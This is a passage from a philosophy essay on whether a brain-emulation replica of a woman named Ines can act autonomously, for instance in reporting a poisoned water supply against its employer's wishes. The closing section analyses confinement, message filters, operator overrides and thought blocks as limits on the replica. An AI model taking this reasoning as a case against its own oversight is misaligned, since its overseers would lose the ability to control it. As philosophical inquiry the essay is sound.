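To show why a computer would be unconscious, they use an example small enough to calculate. A logic gate is a part that turns one or more on-or-off inputs into an on-or-off output. Four gates, called P, Q, R and S, form a system with φ above zero. A simple general-purpose computer made of 117 gates can simulate them, and anyone who knows how to read the computer's states will find the same sequence that the four gates go through.

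However, the computer as a whole has a φ of zero, because a cut can divide it without losing anything. Some of its parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, have values above zero, but their structures are trivial and would be the same whatever system the computer was simulating. The computer does what the four gates do, but by this measure it is a collection of tiny entities, which Tononi and colleagues call "dust". They say that making the computer or the simulated system larger wouldn't change the result.

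The verdict depends on the computer's hardware, not on the program. Tononi and colleagues leave open what to say about quantum computers and fully neuromorphic ones, whose circuits imitate the physical layout of neurons. A brain-like chip with the right feedback between its parts might have a high φ. If the employer moved Ines's replica from an ordinary server to such a chip just before it decided about the papers, its decision could be free, even though the server would have calculated the same steps and produced the same letter. This theory therefore doesn't support the claim that a replica can't be free because it follows a program.

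The claim that a simulation can't cause anything still allows it to have effects in the ordinary sense. Tononi and colleagues say the same of a rock that rolls downhill and crushes an empty car, since neither the rock nor the car exists for itself. The car is still crushed, and they allow people to go on saying that the rock did it. Likewise, the replica's letter would still reach the regulator, but on their view no one would have decided to send it.

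If we grant that the replica is sentient, then by this theory its hardware must contain a conscious whole. The remaining question is whether its experience includes alternatives and reasons, as Ines's does. The theory's objection to replicas on ordinary computers is therefore an objection to assuming they are sentient, and it is only as strong as the case for the theory.

### How well the theory has held up

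*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes an experiment that tested integrated information theory against a rival, global neuronal workspace theory. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed beforehand which results would count against each theory. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely to other areas.

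The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would carry information about what the person saw, and stay synchronised with one another, for as long as the picture was visible. Supporters of the rival theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the picture appeared and another when it vanished.

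Some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, but the researchers didn't find the sustained synchrony, which is a serious problem for a theory that explains consciousness by how parts of the brain interact. They also found information about the pictures at the front, though less than the workspace theory seemed to require, and the second burst was mostly absent. Neither side won. The experiment tested predictions about particular areas of the human brain, so even a complete success would not have shown that a computer with a φ of zero has no experience.

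In *The unfolding argument* (2019), Adrien Doerig and colleagues question whether any experiment could show that. For any network with feedback loops that runs for a limited time, engineers can build another with no loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Instead of sending signals round again, the new network passes them forward through a separate layer of units for each time step. If the original has N units and runs for T steps, the unfolded version needs roughly N × T units. Its φ is zero because nothing feeds back.

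Experimenters usually find out what people are conscious of from what they say or do, and here both networks would say and do the same things. If we trust their reports, the unfolded network is conscious and integrated information theory is false. If we don't, according to this argument, no experiment can tell us that the theory is true. Its supporters answer that researchers should first test it on people, who know their own experience directly, and then apply it to machines. But tests on people can't separate the loops from the work the loops do, because the two come together in a human brain. A successful test might therefore only show that consciousness depends on the work.

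Anyone who agrees with McCarthy about his two noughts-and-crosses programs thinks that machines can behave alike while only one of them chooses. A defender of the replica who accepts this can't conclude that only behaviour matters, and needs to say which internal differences matter and why the difference between Ines's brain and a computer running a model of it isn't one of them.

### Replacing Ines's brain one neuron at a time

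David Chalmers proposes that functional organisation is what matters. *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (Wang, 2026) describes this organisation as a list of a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. This includes much more than behaviour, so two systems can behave the same way but have different organisations. For example, a table of moves and a program that compares moves can play the same game, and a looped network and its unfolded version can produce the same outputs.

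Chalmers argued in "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995) that two systems with the same organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same kind of experience. Imagine that surgeons replace one of Ines's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, then replace another, and continue until her brain is entirely silicon. Since her organisation never changes, she behaves normally and keeps reporting that she sees and feels as before.

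If the silicon brain has no experience, then Ines's experience must have vanished along the way. It might have vanished all at once, but it would be strange if replacing one particular neuron made all the difference. Or it might have faded, so that at some point she had only a dim impression of red while sincerely insisting that it was vivid. She would be thinking clearly but be badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers doesn't call this a contradiction, but he thinks it is so implausible that we should conclude her experience never faded.

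He also imagined a switch that connects the rest of the brain to either an original circuit or its silicon double. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would change a person's experience, say from red to blue and back, without her ever noticing.

The same argument applies to choosing. Suppose the surgeons start work while Ines is deciding what to do about the water. After every replacement she still remembers the cover-up, considers the regulator, fears for her job and responds to the evidence, and she would respond differently if the evidence were different. If the finished silicon brain only simulates choosing, she must have stopped choosing at some point, or chosen less and less over some stretch. Chalmers's switch could then take her from choosing to simulating and back several times while she writes one letter.

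It is even harder to say what has faded in the case of choosing than in the case of colour. A critic can at least imagine that the redness has gone while Ines continues to talk about red. But if choosing consists of weighing alternatives and acting on the result, the preserved organisation already includes it. On Frankfurt's account, the desire that moves her is still the one she wants to be moved by, and on Fischer and Ravizza's, she still responds to reasons. Agent-causal libertarians can object, since they believe in a power to settle choices that isn't part of any organisation. They would have to say whether that power disappears when one of the chips is installed, and observing Ines would not tell them which chip it was.

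The operation ends with a silicon brain, however, not a program on the employer's server. Its chips have the same connections as the neurons they replaced, so it may be the sort of brain-like hardware that Tononi and colleagues do not rule out. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers offered a way to get from the silicon brain to a program. He imagined tiny demons doing the work of the neurons, then had the demons take over one another's work until a single demon kept all the records and made all the changes.

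The surgeons could do the same with chips. One chip would store the states of two neurons and update them in turn, then one chip would handle four, and eventually a single processor would update them all. The states of the model neurons would still depend on one another in the same pattern, but through memory and a shared processor.

Chalmers would say that Ines's organisation survives the merging, so her experience does too. For Tononi and colleagues, the merging breaks up the physical whole, and at some point her experience and her freedom go with it, whatever the silicon Ines says. Their 117-gate computer is a small version of the final stage. They can accept the consequence that Chalmers finds incredible because they never treated accurate reports as proof of experience. Neither argument refutes the other, but Chalmers's shows how much we would have to believe to accept integrated information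 theory, including that Ines could lose her ability to decide halfway through a sentence explaining her decision and still finish the sentence.

### A simulation of a conscious machine

Even people who think machines can be conscious sometimes deny that simulations can be. In *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, the computer scientists Blum and Blum (2022) designed a model called the Conscious Turing Machine. It is a much simplified relative of the workspace theory tested in *Nature*, and not a model of the brain. Millions of processors work out of sight, like an audience in a dark theatre. At each tick of a clock, every processor submits a piece of information, and the pieces compete in pairs over successive rounds. More important pieces are more likely to win. The final winner reaches a stage, which holds one piece at a time and broadcasts it to every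 processor.

If Ines's mind worked this way, one processor might get the question "Should I tell the regulator?" onto the stage. Others would respond with a memory of an earlier silence, a guess about her manager's reaction or a picture of the town. Some of these would reach the stage and prompt further responses until the process settled on one course of action.

Blum and Blum define free will as the ability to break the laws of physics, so they conclude that nobody has it. But a machine can have the feeling of free will, which they define as conscious knowledge that one faces a choice and can work out what would follow from each option before picking the best. Their other paper from that year, *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, adds the "exercise" of free will, which means choosing whichever option one believes to be most useful. Blum and Blum think the feeling comes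 from recognising that there are choices and that settling them takes more thought, whereas Lloyd traces it to being unable to foresee one's own decision.

Blum and Blum then consider a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, simulating their conscious machine. They deny that this simulation would have the feeling of free will. In the original machine, being conscious of something means that all the processors receive the broadcast at once. A universal machine works through the processors one after another, so they argue that it would record that the processors had all received the broadcast at once but would not experience this.

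Their later statement is more cautious. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) claims that simulations that alter the machine's key internal structures will not "in general" experience what it experiences, and adds that other designs might be conscious. The free-will paper doesn't repeat the claim about universal machines.

The caution seems wise, because it isn't clear why strict simultaneity should matter. The sample design in the 2024 paper has 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) processors, and one of its suggested clock speeds is eight ticks a second. A computer that delivered the broadcast to one processor at a time would need to make about 134 million deliveries a second to reach them all within a tick, a modest rate for a modern machine. The processors run on faster clocks of their own, but the software could pause them all until the last delivery. Signals in a brain don't arrive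 everywhere at exactly the same instant either. If the requirement is only that every processor has received the broadcast before any of them acts on it, a simulation can meet it.

Even if the Blums were right, the replica would lack a feeling but would still compare going to the regulator with keeping quiet and act on the comparison, which is most of what they mean by exercising free will. It might be like someone who makes decisions without any sense of making them. That would be strange for a replica of Ines, who is well aware that she has a decision to make, and hard to reconcile with the assumption that the replica is sentient and faithful.

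### A body that can die

While the objection from integrated information theory concerns the computer's wiring, enactivists, whose family of views treats the mind as an activity of a whole organism, object that the computer isn't alive. In "Defining Agency" (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde say that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, initiate some of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by a norm of its own. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is a simple example. Sugar is good for it because it falls apart without food, and nobody else had to decide that. Critics of replicas can argue that nothing is good or bad for a program in this way. If the employer cuts the power, the replica stops, but it wasn't doing anything to keep itself going.

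Wang bases a related argument on "mortal computation", which is computation that can't outlive the hardware it runs on. Ordinary software is "immortal" because anyone can copy it to a new machine when the old one breaks. A mortal computer learns by adapting to the quirks of its own parts, so its settings would be useless in any other machine. Wang thinks consciousness is like this. A brain has to burn energy constantly to stay in working order, its settings suit only that brain, and it wears out. He notes that the brain's energy use falls markedly in deep anaesthesia and coma.

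Wang uses this against gradual replacement. A neuron's function depends partly on its chemistry, nearby blood vessels and supporting cells. A chip might match its electrical signals for a while, but Wang doubts it could keep up the slow adjustments a living neuron makes. He grants that a perfect substitute is conceivable but denies that the laws of nature allow one. Ines's brain also constantly replaces its own material, but he says it does so by maintaining and repairing itself, whereas the surgeons substitute something from outside.

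If he is right about the chips, the surgeons can't keep Ines's organisation fixed, which Chalmers's argument requires them to do. But then the silicon Ines would presumably begin to act differently, even if only after months, and we would have a poor copy instead of a faithful one that doesn't choose. Wang's closing dilemma also leaves room for a replica that chooses. If an upload isn't conscious, he says, it continues nothing worth having, and if it is conscious, its consciousness belongs to it and not to the original person. The second possibility would disappoint Ines if she hoped to live forever, but it doesn't rule out the upload being a new individual that makes its own decisions.

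The usual reply to both views is that engineers can emulate a body too. They could model Ines's heart, hormones, gut and immune system, and let the model brain regulate them. Minnick and colleagues already gave their model flies simulated bodies. Blackford and Broderick (2014), in *Intelligence Unbound*, describe uploaded people living in virtual worlds fitted to their needs while staying in contact with the world outside. A simulated Ines could get hungry in such a virtual world, look for food and collapse if she didn't find any.

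Enactivists can reply that simulated food nourishes nothing, just as a simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet. The computer uses the same electricity whether the simulated Ines eats or starves. A replica with a robot body would meet this objection better. The Blums' design includes processors that monitor fuel and temperature, and a replica in a robot might have to find a socket before its battery ran out. Its continued existence would then depend partly on what it did, though it still wouldn't rebuild its own parts as a cell does. Di Paolo and colleagues also argue in *Sensorimotor Life* (2017) that norms can come from habits that sustain themselves through practice, as well as from metabolism. A replica could have such habits.

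Ines's decision also probably doesn't depend on her metabolism in the way the bacterium's swimming does. She probably cares about poisoned water partly because she has a body that poison could harm. But she isn't drinking this water, and going to the regulator may cost her the salary that feeds her. People regularly act on concerns that do nothing for their own survival. Those concerns may have needed a living body to develop, but it doesn't follow that a mind that already has them needs one to act on them.

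### Body and soul

Some religious writers also reject replicas for lacking the right kind of body, but on different grounds. Chiriac (2025), in *The Dilemmas of Moral Autonomy in the Transfer of Human Consciousness*, contrasts them with secular writers who follow Kant and Frankfurt and hold that moral autonomy can survive a transfer to a machine as long as the ordering of the person's desires stays the same. Catholic thinkers such as Karol Wojtyła, later Pope John Paul II, hold that a person is a single substance of body and soul, so there is no separate mind to transfer. Among Protestants, Karl Barth held that a person exists in relationship with God and other people, and Dietrich Bonhoeffer took moral responsibility to involve living for others, which Chiriac says no algorithm could capture. The Orthodox theologian John Zizioulas likewise thought that relationships make someone a person.

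Chiriac accuses the secular view of repeating Descartes' division between mind and body. Wang, who isn't arguing from religion, makes much the same charge against the idea that the mind is a program. The charge is only partly fair. Someone can believe that the same song exists on vinyl and as a digital file without believing that songs can exist without any recording. Likewise, under Chalmers's argument, every mind needs some physical basis, but that basis doesn't have to be living tissue.

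Emulating Ines's body doesn't answer Wojtyła's objection, because the model wouldn't be the body that is one substance with her soul. Turing considered a version of this objection in 1950. He didn't accept the theology, but replied on its own terms that the objection seemed to limit God's power. If God can give a soul to any creature he sees fit, he could presumably give one to a machine. Turing compared building such machines to having children, since in both cases people would only provide homes for souls that God creates. A believer can answer that God could do this but hasn't promised to. In that case the objection gives a reason to doubt that the replica has a soul, but doesn't show that it couldn't have one.

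The views based on relationships may leave more room for a replica than Chiriac allows. If Ines's relationships are part of what makes her who she is, a copy of her brain lacks that part, since her husband, for example, isn't married to the program. But a replica that answers questions, makes promises and worries about a town's water would soon have relationships of its own.

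## Is a replica's character its own if the replica has no past?

When the employer first runs Ines's replica, it has no past or relationships of its own. It remembers keeping quiet about the padded expense claim, but Ines was the one who kept quiet. Its hatred of cover-ups comes from her life too. Suppose that in her twenties Ines managed a hostel and said nothing about a faulty boiler, because she didn't want trouble with the owner. The fumes put a guest in hospital. She was ashamed for years, and slowly became someone who would not help to hide a danger. The replica has the shame and the conviction from the start, though it did not live through the events that produced them.

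Its memories are at least partly true. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker used the term "quasi-memory" for an apparent memory caused in the right way by an experience that somebody had, not necessarily the one remembering it. The replica quasi-remembers the hostel, and it is right about the boiler, the owner and the guest. At worst it is wrong about who was there, and it can avoid that mistake if it knows that it is a replica.

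Nobody chose the replica's traits the way engineers would if they were designing a character for a purpose. So if the character is not the replica's own, the reason must be that the replica did nothing to form it.

### Structure and history

For Harry Frankfurt, the replica's missing past makes no difference. In *Moral Responsibility*, Alfred Mele (2025) quotes a later paper in which Frankfurt says of someone who wholeheartedly supports his own desire that "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt's only other condition is that the desire fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's mind. The replica wholeheartedly supports its desire to expose the company, and that desire fits its mind as well as it would fit Ines's.

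Mele disagrees with Frankfurt about what makes a value someone's own. Their dispute is mainly about moral responsibility, but autonomy depends on this question too. Mele supports his view with cases like that of Beth, which *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility* (Matheson, 2018) discusses at length. Beth has always been exceptionally kind. One night psychologists replace her values with a serial killer's but leave her memories alone. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, decides that morality is a system for weaklings, and kills him that afternoon without inner conflict. On Frankfurt's theory, she is as responsible as any other wholehearted killer, yet many people think she isn't responsible. If they are right, it matters how she came to have her values.

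It doesn't follow that everyone needs a past. Mele proposes that an agent isn't morally responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Someone recently changed them, suddenly and radically, without her consent and through no fault of hers, and the change made the action attractive.
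4. Because of the change, she can't bring herself to do anything else, or can do so only because of other values that the manipulators gave her.

A faithful replica doesn't meet these conditions. If it is a new individual, it had no earlier values to overturn. If it is a continuation of Ines, the copying left her values unchanged. Beth's case is disturbing because the psychologists overwrote a kind woman's values, but nobody existed on the employer's server before the replica.

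Matheson thinks that even Beth's case doesn't show that history matters. He proposes that a mental state is someone's own if it belongs to, or is partly grounded in, a coherent set of her mental states. He explains coherence by imagining an ideal narrator who knows everything in the person's mind and tries to tell an intelligible story about why she acted. The story must connect her action to her memories and plans as well as her motive. The narrator can't tell such a story about Beth, because she remembers only the life of a kind person. If the psychologists had replaced her memories too, the story would make sense, and Matheson accepts that the killer would then own the killing. He adds that, on a psychological view of identity, the killer would no longer be Beth.

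The narrator would have no trouble with the replica, which writes to the regulator because it remembers the hostel, is still ashamed and can't bear to let another danger stay hidden. According to Matheson, these memories need not be true. He compares responsible agents to cakes. Making a cake normally takes mixing and baking, but if a god created one in an instant, it would still be a cake.

Unlike a cake, a banknote has to come from the right source, so even a perfect copy is a forgery if the right bank didn't issue it. Historical theorists need to say what kind of history makes a person's character her own. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answer that she must have taken responsibility for the process that produces her actions. As Mele explains, they think this requires her to see that her choices affect the world, and to see herself as a fair target for reactions such as gratitude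 and resentment. She must also base these beliefs on her evidence. Children usually get that evidence by doing things and seeing what happens. If everyone has to get it that way, nobody can be responsible for her first action.

The replica has both beliefs from the start, but the evidence for them comes from Ines's life. When the guest went to hospital, she learned what her choices could do. It isn't clear whether her experience counts as the replica's own evidence, though the replica learns the same lesson from the quasi-memory.

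Mele doubts that the source of such beliefs matters so much. He imagines Phil, a kind man who has concluded from philosophical arguments that nobody deserves credit or blame. Overnight, surgeons give him the opposite belief without drawing on anything he has experienced. The next morning he spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny him that credit just because the surgeons supplied the belief.

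### Swampman and the minutelings

A more radical objection is that the replica has no convictions at all. Donald Davidson, in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But Davidson argued that Swampman has no thoughts. In his view, it can't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and it can't mean anything by "house", because it never learned the word from houses or from people talking about them.

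Someone without thoughts has no aims or reasons, and so no autonomy. But the replica's resemblance to Ines is not a coincidence. It uses the word "water" as it does because Ines learned the word as a child and the scanner copied the results. Davidson also says in a note that he isn't claiming an artificially created being could not think. Swampman, he writes, "simply needs time" to acquire the right causal history.

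A strict follower of Davidson might insist that the replica's words about water mean nothing until it has encountered water itself, or at least dealt with people who have. The letter it writes in its first hour would then be meaningless, even though the regulator can read it, send an inspector and find the poison. That is hard to believe, and even if it were true, the replica's words would lack meaning only until it had that contact.

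Mele has invented beings of this kind to test theories of responsibility, including Athena, who comes into existence by magic as a complete adult with beliefs, desires and values. Mele isn't sure she is possible, since Davidson may be right. But if she is, he thinks she could be responsible for the first thing she does, so not everyone needs a past to be responsible. His reason is that Athena has a robust ability to get rid of any of her values. If she keeps them anyway, he sees nothing to stop her from possessing them autonomously, other things being equal.

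Mele's "minutelings" are closer to the replica. Technicians grow cloned human bodies without waking them, then give each one the complete psychological profile of a real person, including copies of that person's memories. The minuteling wakes, faces a moral decision and dies within a minute. Mele thinks its thoughts would be genuine even if Davidson is right about Athena, because they come from a real person's mind. He believes a minuteling is a different person from the one whose profile it received, but says he is agnostic about whether it is responsible for its decision.

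### Is the replica Ines continued?

If the replica is Ines, it managed the hostel. It has the history that Fischer and Ravizza require, and any self-forming actions that Robert Kane would credit to her. If it is someone new, it starts with neither. Frankfurt and Matheson don't need to settle whether the replica is Ines, because on their theories it owns its character either way.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, sorts the main theories of personal identity by what they require for survival. Biological theories require the person's brain or body to survive, so under them the replica is a new individual. Psychological theories require the right kind of continuity between earlier and later mental states, which the replica may have. Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. Under these theories, the replica is someone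 else because Ines walked out of the scanner unharmed and is her own closest continuer, but it would have been Ines if the scan had destroyed her brain. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17% a biological one.

Psychological theories face a problem because Ines is still alive. She and the replica soon know different things, so they can hardly be one person. Chalmers thinks the best reply is to treat the case as fission, in which one person divides into two. Derek Parfit held that someone who divides is not identical to either of the resulting people, but has the relation that matters in survival with each of them. On that view, Ines's past leads to the replica as well as to the woman still working in the archive. Chalmers is more sympathetic to psychological theories than to biological ones, but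 says he isn't sure.

Bauer, in *The Problem of Smith*, argues that a copy is always a new person. In his example, Smith has his mind uploaded, and three men wake up remembering being Smith, one in his old body and two in new ones. But one man can't be three. Bauer concludes that an immaterial soul, which nobody can copy, makes Smith who he is, and that the men in the new bodies are new persons with his memories. His counting argument refutes the claim that all three are Smith, but not Parfit's view, which avoids that claim. Someone could also agree that the copies are new persons without believing in souls.

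Tying ownership to identity has a strange result if the closest-continuer theory is true. Imagine two versions of the scan that produce the same file. In one, Ines dies in the scanner, and in the other she goes back to work. In both, the replica reads the same papers, remembers the same hostel and writes the same letter. If the replica must be Ines to own her convictions, it owns them in the first version but not in the second, because of what happened to another body. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts like this, and it seems no more acceptable for the ownership of a conviction to depend on them.

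A historical theorist could avoid this by requiring only that the replica's character descend in the right way from the choices that formed it, whoever made them. Descent alone can't be enough, since a student doesn't make a teacher's opinions her own just by adopting them. But along with Ines's opinions, the replica has her reasons for them and her memory of getting things wrong, so it can reconsider whether the grounds for a conviction are any good.

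### An hour after starting

Suppose, then, that the replica is a new individual. An hour after starting, it reads the papers about the poisoned water and writes to the regulator. That same day, Ines comes across the papers in the archive and writes to the regulator too.

The replica understands the papers as well as Ines does, and different papers would have led it to act differently. But for some twenty years Ines could have gone back to keeping quiet and didn't. If Athena can drop her values instantly, she has the chance to reject them from her first moment. Neither Ines nor the replica can do that. The replica can question a conviction within the hour, but getting rid of a bad one might take years, as it took Ines years to stop being someone who looks away.

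Ines therefore deserves some credit for having become a person who would write the letter, and the replica doesn't. But the letter can still be the replica's own doing. A woman who has always been brave acts as much from her own character as one who had to overcome her fear, even though only the second can take credit for the change.

Mele says it might be true that an agent who is not responsible for any part of the state of mind that led to an action lacks "full-blown" responsibility for that action. On this principle, the hour-old replica could have some responsibility for its letter, but less than Ines has for hers.

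### An unchosen upbringing

Children don't choose their first values either. Mele points out that newborn babies aren't responsible for anything. If they grow into children who are responsible for some of what they do, a child's first responsible action must come from a state of mind that she wasn't responsible for. So the replica can't be disqualified merely because it wasn't responsible for its starting character. A sceptic can deny that children ever become responsible, but that would mean Ines never became responsible either.

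The comparison isn't perfect. A child's first decisions are about small things, such as helping a playmate find his shoes, and her values are still forming. The replica starts with an adult's settled convictions, and its first decision could ruin a company. Mele thinks this jarring combination may explain why people find it so hard to judge beings like Athena. By the time children become responsible, they have also seen what their behaviour leads to and changed some of it.

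Philosophers disagree about whether the source of a child's first values matters. According to Mele, Michael McKenna considers a young child's first values "dumb luck" and suggests that only their content matters, since some values are so bad that they impair moral agency. Mele replies with the case of Mickey, a kind little boy. If manipulators gave him a little rascal's values overnight and he was cruel the next morning, blaming him would seem unfair. Mickey had modestly helped to shape the values he lost. The replica has lost no such values, so Mele's reply doesn't count against it. The replica also fits well with Ishtiyaque Haji's view, as Mele describes it, that a responsible agent needs no past, but that if she has one, it must be of the right sort.

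In one way, the replica's start compares well with an ordinary upbringing. Parents and teachers decide which values to instil, sometimes for their own convenience. Ines came to hate cover-ups because she saw what her silence had done, not to influence a replica.

### Ten years later

Over the next ten years, as it works and argues with people, the replica comes to think that much of Ines's discretion was cowardice. It begins to speak up about small things such as padded expenses. It also wonders whether its hatred of cover-ups is anything more than her shame about the hostel. After reading about disclosures that hurt innocent people, it decides that some secrets are worth keeping, but not those about dangers to health. Ines has grown more cautious. When papers about a second poisoned town turn up, the replica reports them, though Ines would not.

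The replica has changed some of the convictions behind this decision, and has examined and kept others that it inherited. Both kinds can be its own, just as someone raised in a religion can make it her own by thinking it through and staying.

The replica's judgment of Ines's convictions can still be its own, even if the standards it used also came from her. In the same way, a daughter's rejection of her parents' snobbery is still hers if she rejects it because they taught her to be fair.

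After ten years, the replica would meet Davidson's requirement, since it would have dealt with the world for itself. It would also meet Fischer and Ravizza's requirement for evidence, having seen the effects of its own disclosures. Kane's requirement is harder to meet, because a replica with a deterministic program could run for a century without performing a self-forming action.

The replica's character becomes more its own over the ten years because it questions and revises its values, not merely because time passes. If it had spent the decade answering questions about filing and never doubted anything, its character would be hardly more its own than on the first day. The replica had the ability to question and revise its values from the beginning, and that ability already gives it a good claim to be acting on its own values when it is an hour old. Revising them later also makes it partly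 responsible for what they are.

### The original's wrongs and promises

The replica is probably not to blame for the boiler, however ashamed it feels, because it is a new individual that did nothing wrong at the hostel. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains, John Locke held people accountable only for actions that their present consciousness reaches back to. The replica remembers standing in the hostel and deciding to say nothing, so on Locke's view it may be as guilty as Ines. But then, if the employer ran a thousand replicas, there would be a thousand more culprits for one person's silence.

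But direct blame is only one way of holding someone to account. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) defends the view that each agent lasts only a short time, so even an ordinary adult is a different agent from her younger self. It argues that this view fits our practices better than one might expect, because we also treat people as complicit, liable or open to criticism. People could criticise the replica if it still approved of the silence. They could also ask it to tell the injured guest what it knows, without treating it as the person who kept quiet.

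Promises raise a similar problem. Ines promised the company confidentiality when it hired her, and the employer might argue that her promise binds the replica. But Chalmers finds it natural to say that when an upload runs alongside the original person, the original keeps their possessions and friends and the upload has no right to them. If the replica has no right to Ines's salary, it is hard to see why it should owe the confidentiality she promised in return.

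Some duties come with what the replica knows. Suppose a colleague once told Ines in confidence that he was ill. The replica never promised him anything, but it ought to keep his secret because telling people would hurt him and nobody needs to know. Someone who finds a stranger's diary ought not to publish it for the same reason. The townspeople, however, need to know about their water, and Ines's promise to the company wouldn't oblige even her to hide it from them.

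## Which programmed limits take autonomy away?

Nothing Ines promised obliges the replica to hide the poisoned water, so an employer that wants silence has to program it in. Engineers could do this in several ways, and some would leave the replica much more in charge of itself than others. The point at which the limit acts on a decision matters most. Tononi and colleagues' four freedoms suggest the same approach, since a replica that can no longer act may still be able to imagine, evaluate and decide.

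### Where a limit can act

Confinement limits the replica through its surroundings. The employer keeps it on one server and gives it no way to move or copy itself elsewhere. The replica can think about leaving, want to leave and decide to leave, but it can't act on that decision. It can still write to the regulator. Someone living on an island without a boat is in much the same position, and she may run her own life as well as anyone on the mainland.

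A message block stops an action the replica has already chosen. The replica reads the papers, decides to report the company, and writes and sends a letter, but a filter deletes it before it leaves the server. Everything up to the deletion happens as it would in Ines.

An override changes the replica's decision but not its wants. For example, an operator might follow the replica's deliberation on a screen and, when it settles on disclosure, adjust the model neurons so that it intends to keep quiet instead. The replica has thought of the regulator and wanted to write, but it finds itself filing the papers, still angry and unable to explain why. If the operator also changed its wants, so that it was glad to keep quiet, she would be implanting a motive, which raises different questions.

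A thought block acts even earlier. The replica understands that the company has poisoned the water and may be miserable about it. It might complain to its manager. But it never thinks of telling anyone outside the company, so it never wants, decides or tries to.

This would probably be the hardest limit to build. Ines's idea of going to the regulator draws on her shame about the hostel, her knowledge of what regulators do and her memory of a colleague who wrote to a newspaper. Engineers couldn't delete all of that without damaging much else. They would more likely add software that detects the idea as it forms and disrupts it. If a visitor says "You could tell the regulator", the software would also have to make the replica mishear the remark, forget it or fail to take it in. Keeping out a single thought therefore means interfering with how the replica listens, reads and remembers.

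### Twenty situations

Suppose that over several years Ines faces twenty situations in which she has good reason to reveal something. She considers it every time and discloses the information in fifteen. In the other five she keeps quiet out of loyalty to her colleagues, and she stands by that loyalty. The faithful replica does the same. The operator of the overridden replica reverses only the five disclosures that would cost the company most. The table gives these invented numbers and the verdict under each of two theories.

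| | Considers revealing | Decides to reveal | Reveals | Responds to reasons? | Moved by the desire it wants to be moved by? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines and the faithful replica | 20 | 15 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Confined replica | 20 | 15 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Message-blocked replica | 20 | 15 | 0 | Yes, in what it decides | Yes, though its attempts fail |
| Overridden replica | 20 | 15, of which the operator reverses 5 | 10 | Not in the 5 reversals | Not in the 5 reversals |
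| Thought-blocked replica | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Apparently yes |

The message-blocked replica and the thought-blocked replica both reveal nothing, so anyone who counted only disclosures would think the two limits did the same damage. Burdman (2021), in *A Pluralistic Account of Degrees of Control in Addiction*, suggests a way to tell them apart. He takes the degree of control that someone has at a given time to be the degree to which she would respond to sufficient reasons to do otherwise. If silence is what the replica normally does, each of the twenty situations tests whether it would respond to a reason to break that silence. A rough score is

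control = situations in which the replica responds by revealing / 20

Ines scores 15/20, or 0.75, and the overridden replica scores 10/20, or 0.5. The message-blocked replica scores 0.75 if we count the decisions it reaches and 0 if we count their results. The thought-blocked replica scores 0 either way. This scoring is a crude use of Burdman's idea because it gives a small leak the same weight as a poisoned town.

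The fifth column uses the test for reasons-responsiveness in *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010). We keep the kind of process that actually produced the behaviour, vary the reasons, and see whether the agent responds suitably. The message-blocked replica passes because it reaches its decisions by Ines's ordinary reasoning. In the five reversals, the operator produced the overridden replica's silence. It would make no difference if she had excellent judgment and reversed only decisions Ines would have regretted. The operator's secret adjustments would also fail Fischer's ownership condition, even if the behaviour they produced responded to reasons.

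The thought-blocked replica fails because it can't recognise any of the twenty situations as a reason to tell someone outside. Its good reasoning about filing, friendship and its own mistakes doesn't help if the question is whether its silence responds to reasons, though a defender might say that its reasoning as a whole passes.

The last column uses Frankfurt's account of higher-order desires. The message-blocked replica is angry about the water and wants its anger to move it, and the anger does. In each reversal, the overridden replica is in the same position as Frankfurt's addict. The thought-blocked replica has no such conflict. It wants to get on with its work and is content to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt says that someone's will is free if she could make any of her first-order desires effective. The replica has no desire to tell the regulator, so the block does not make it fail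 that condition either.

A defender of the higher-order account could reply that the replica still hates cover-ups and wants that hatred to guide it, but the hatred no longer does. This is a good reply if the engineers left the hatred alone, though the replica would then have a frustration it can't put into words. If they had dulled the hatred too, the account would give no grounds for objection. Reasons-responsiveness gives the better verdict on the thought block because it compares the replica's behaviour with the reasons there are, not just with the desires the replica has.

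### Losing an option and losing autonomy

Frankfurt distinguishes freedom of action, which is being free to do what one wants, from freedom of the will, which is being free to want what one wants. He points out that someone who has lost freedom of action without knowing it may have a will as free as before. The message-blocked replica is in this position, since its letters vanish but it forms its intentions as Ines does.

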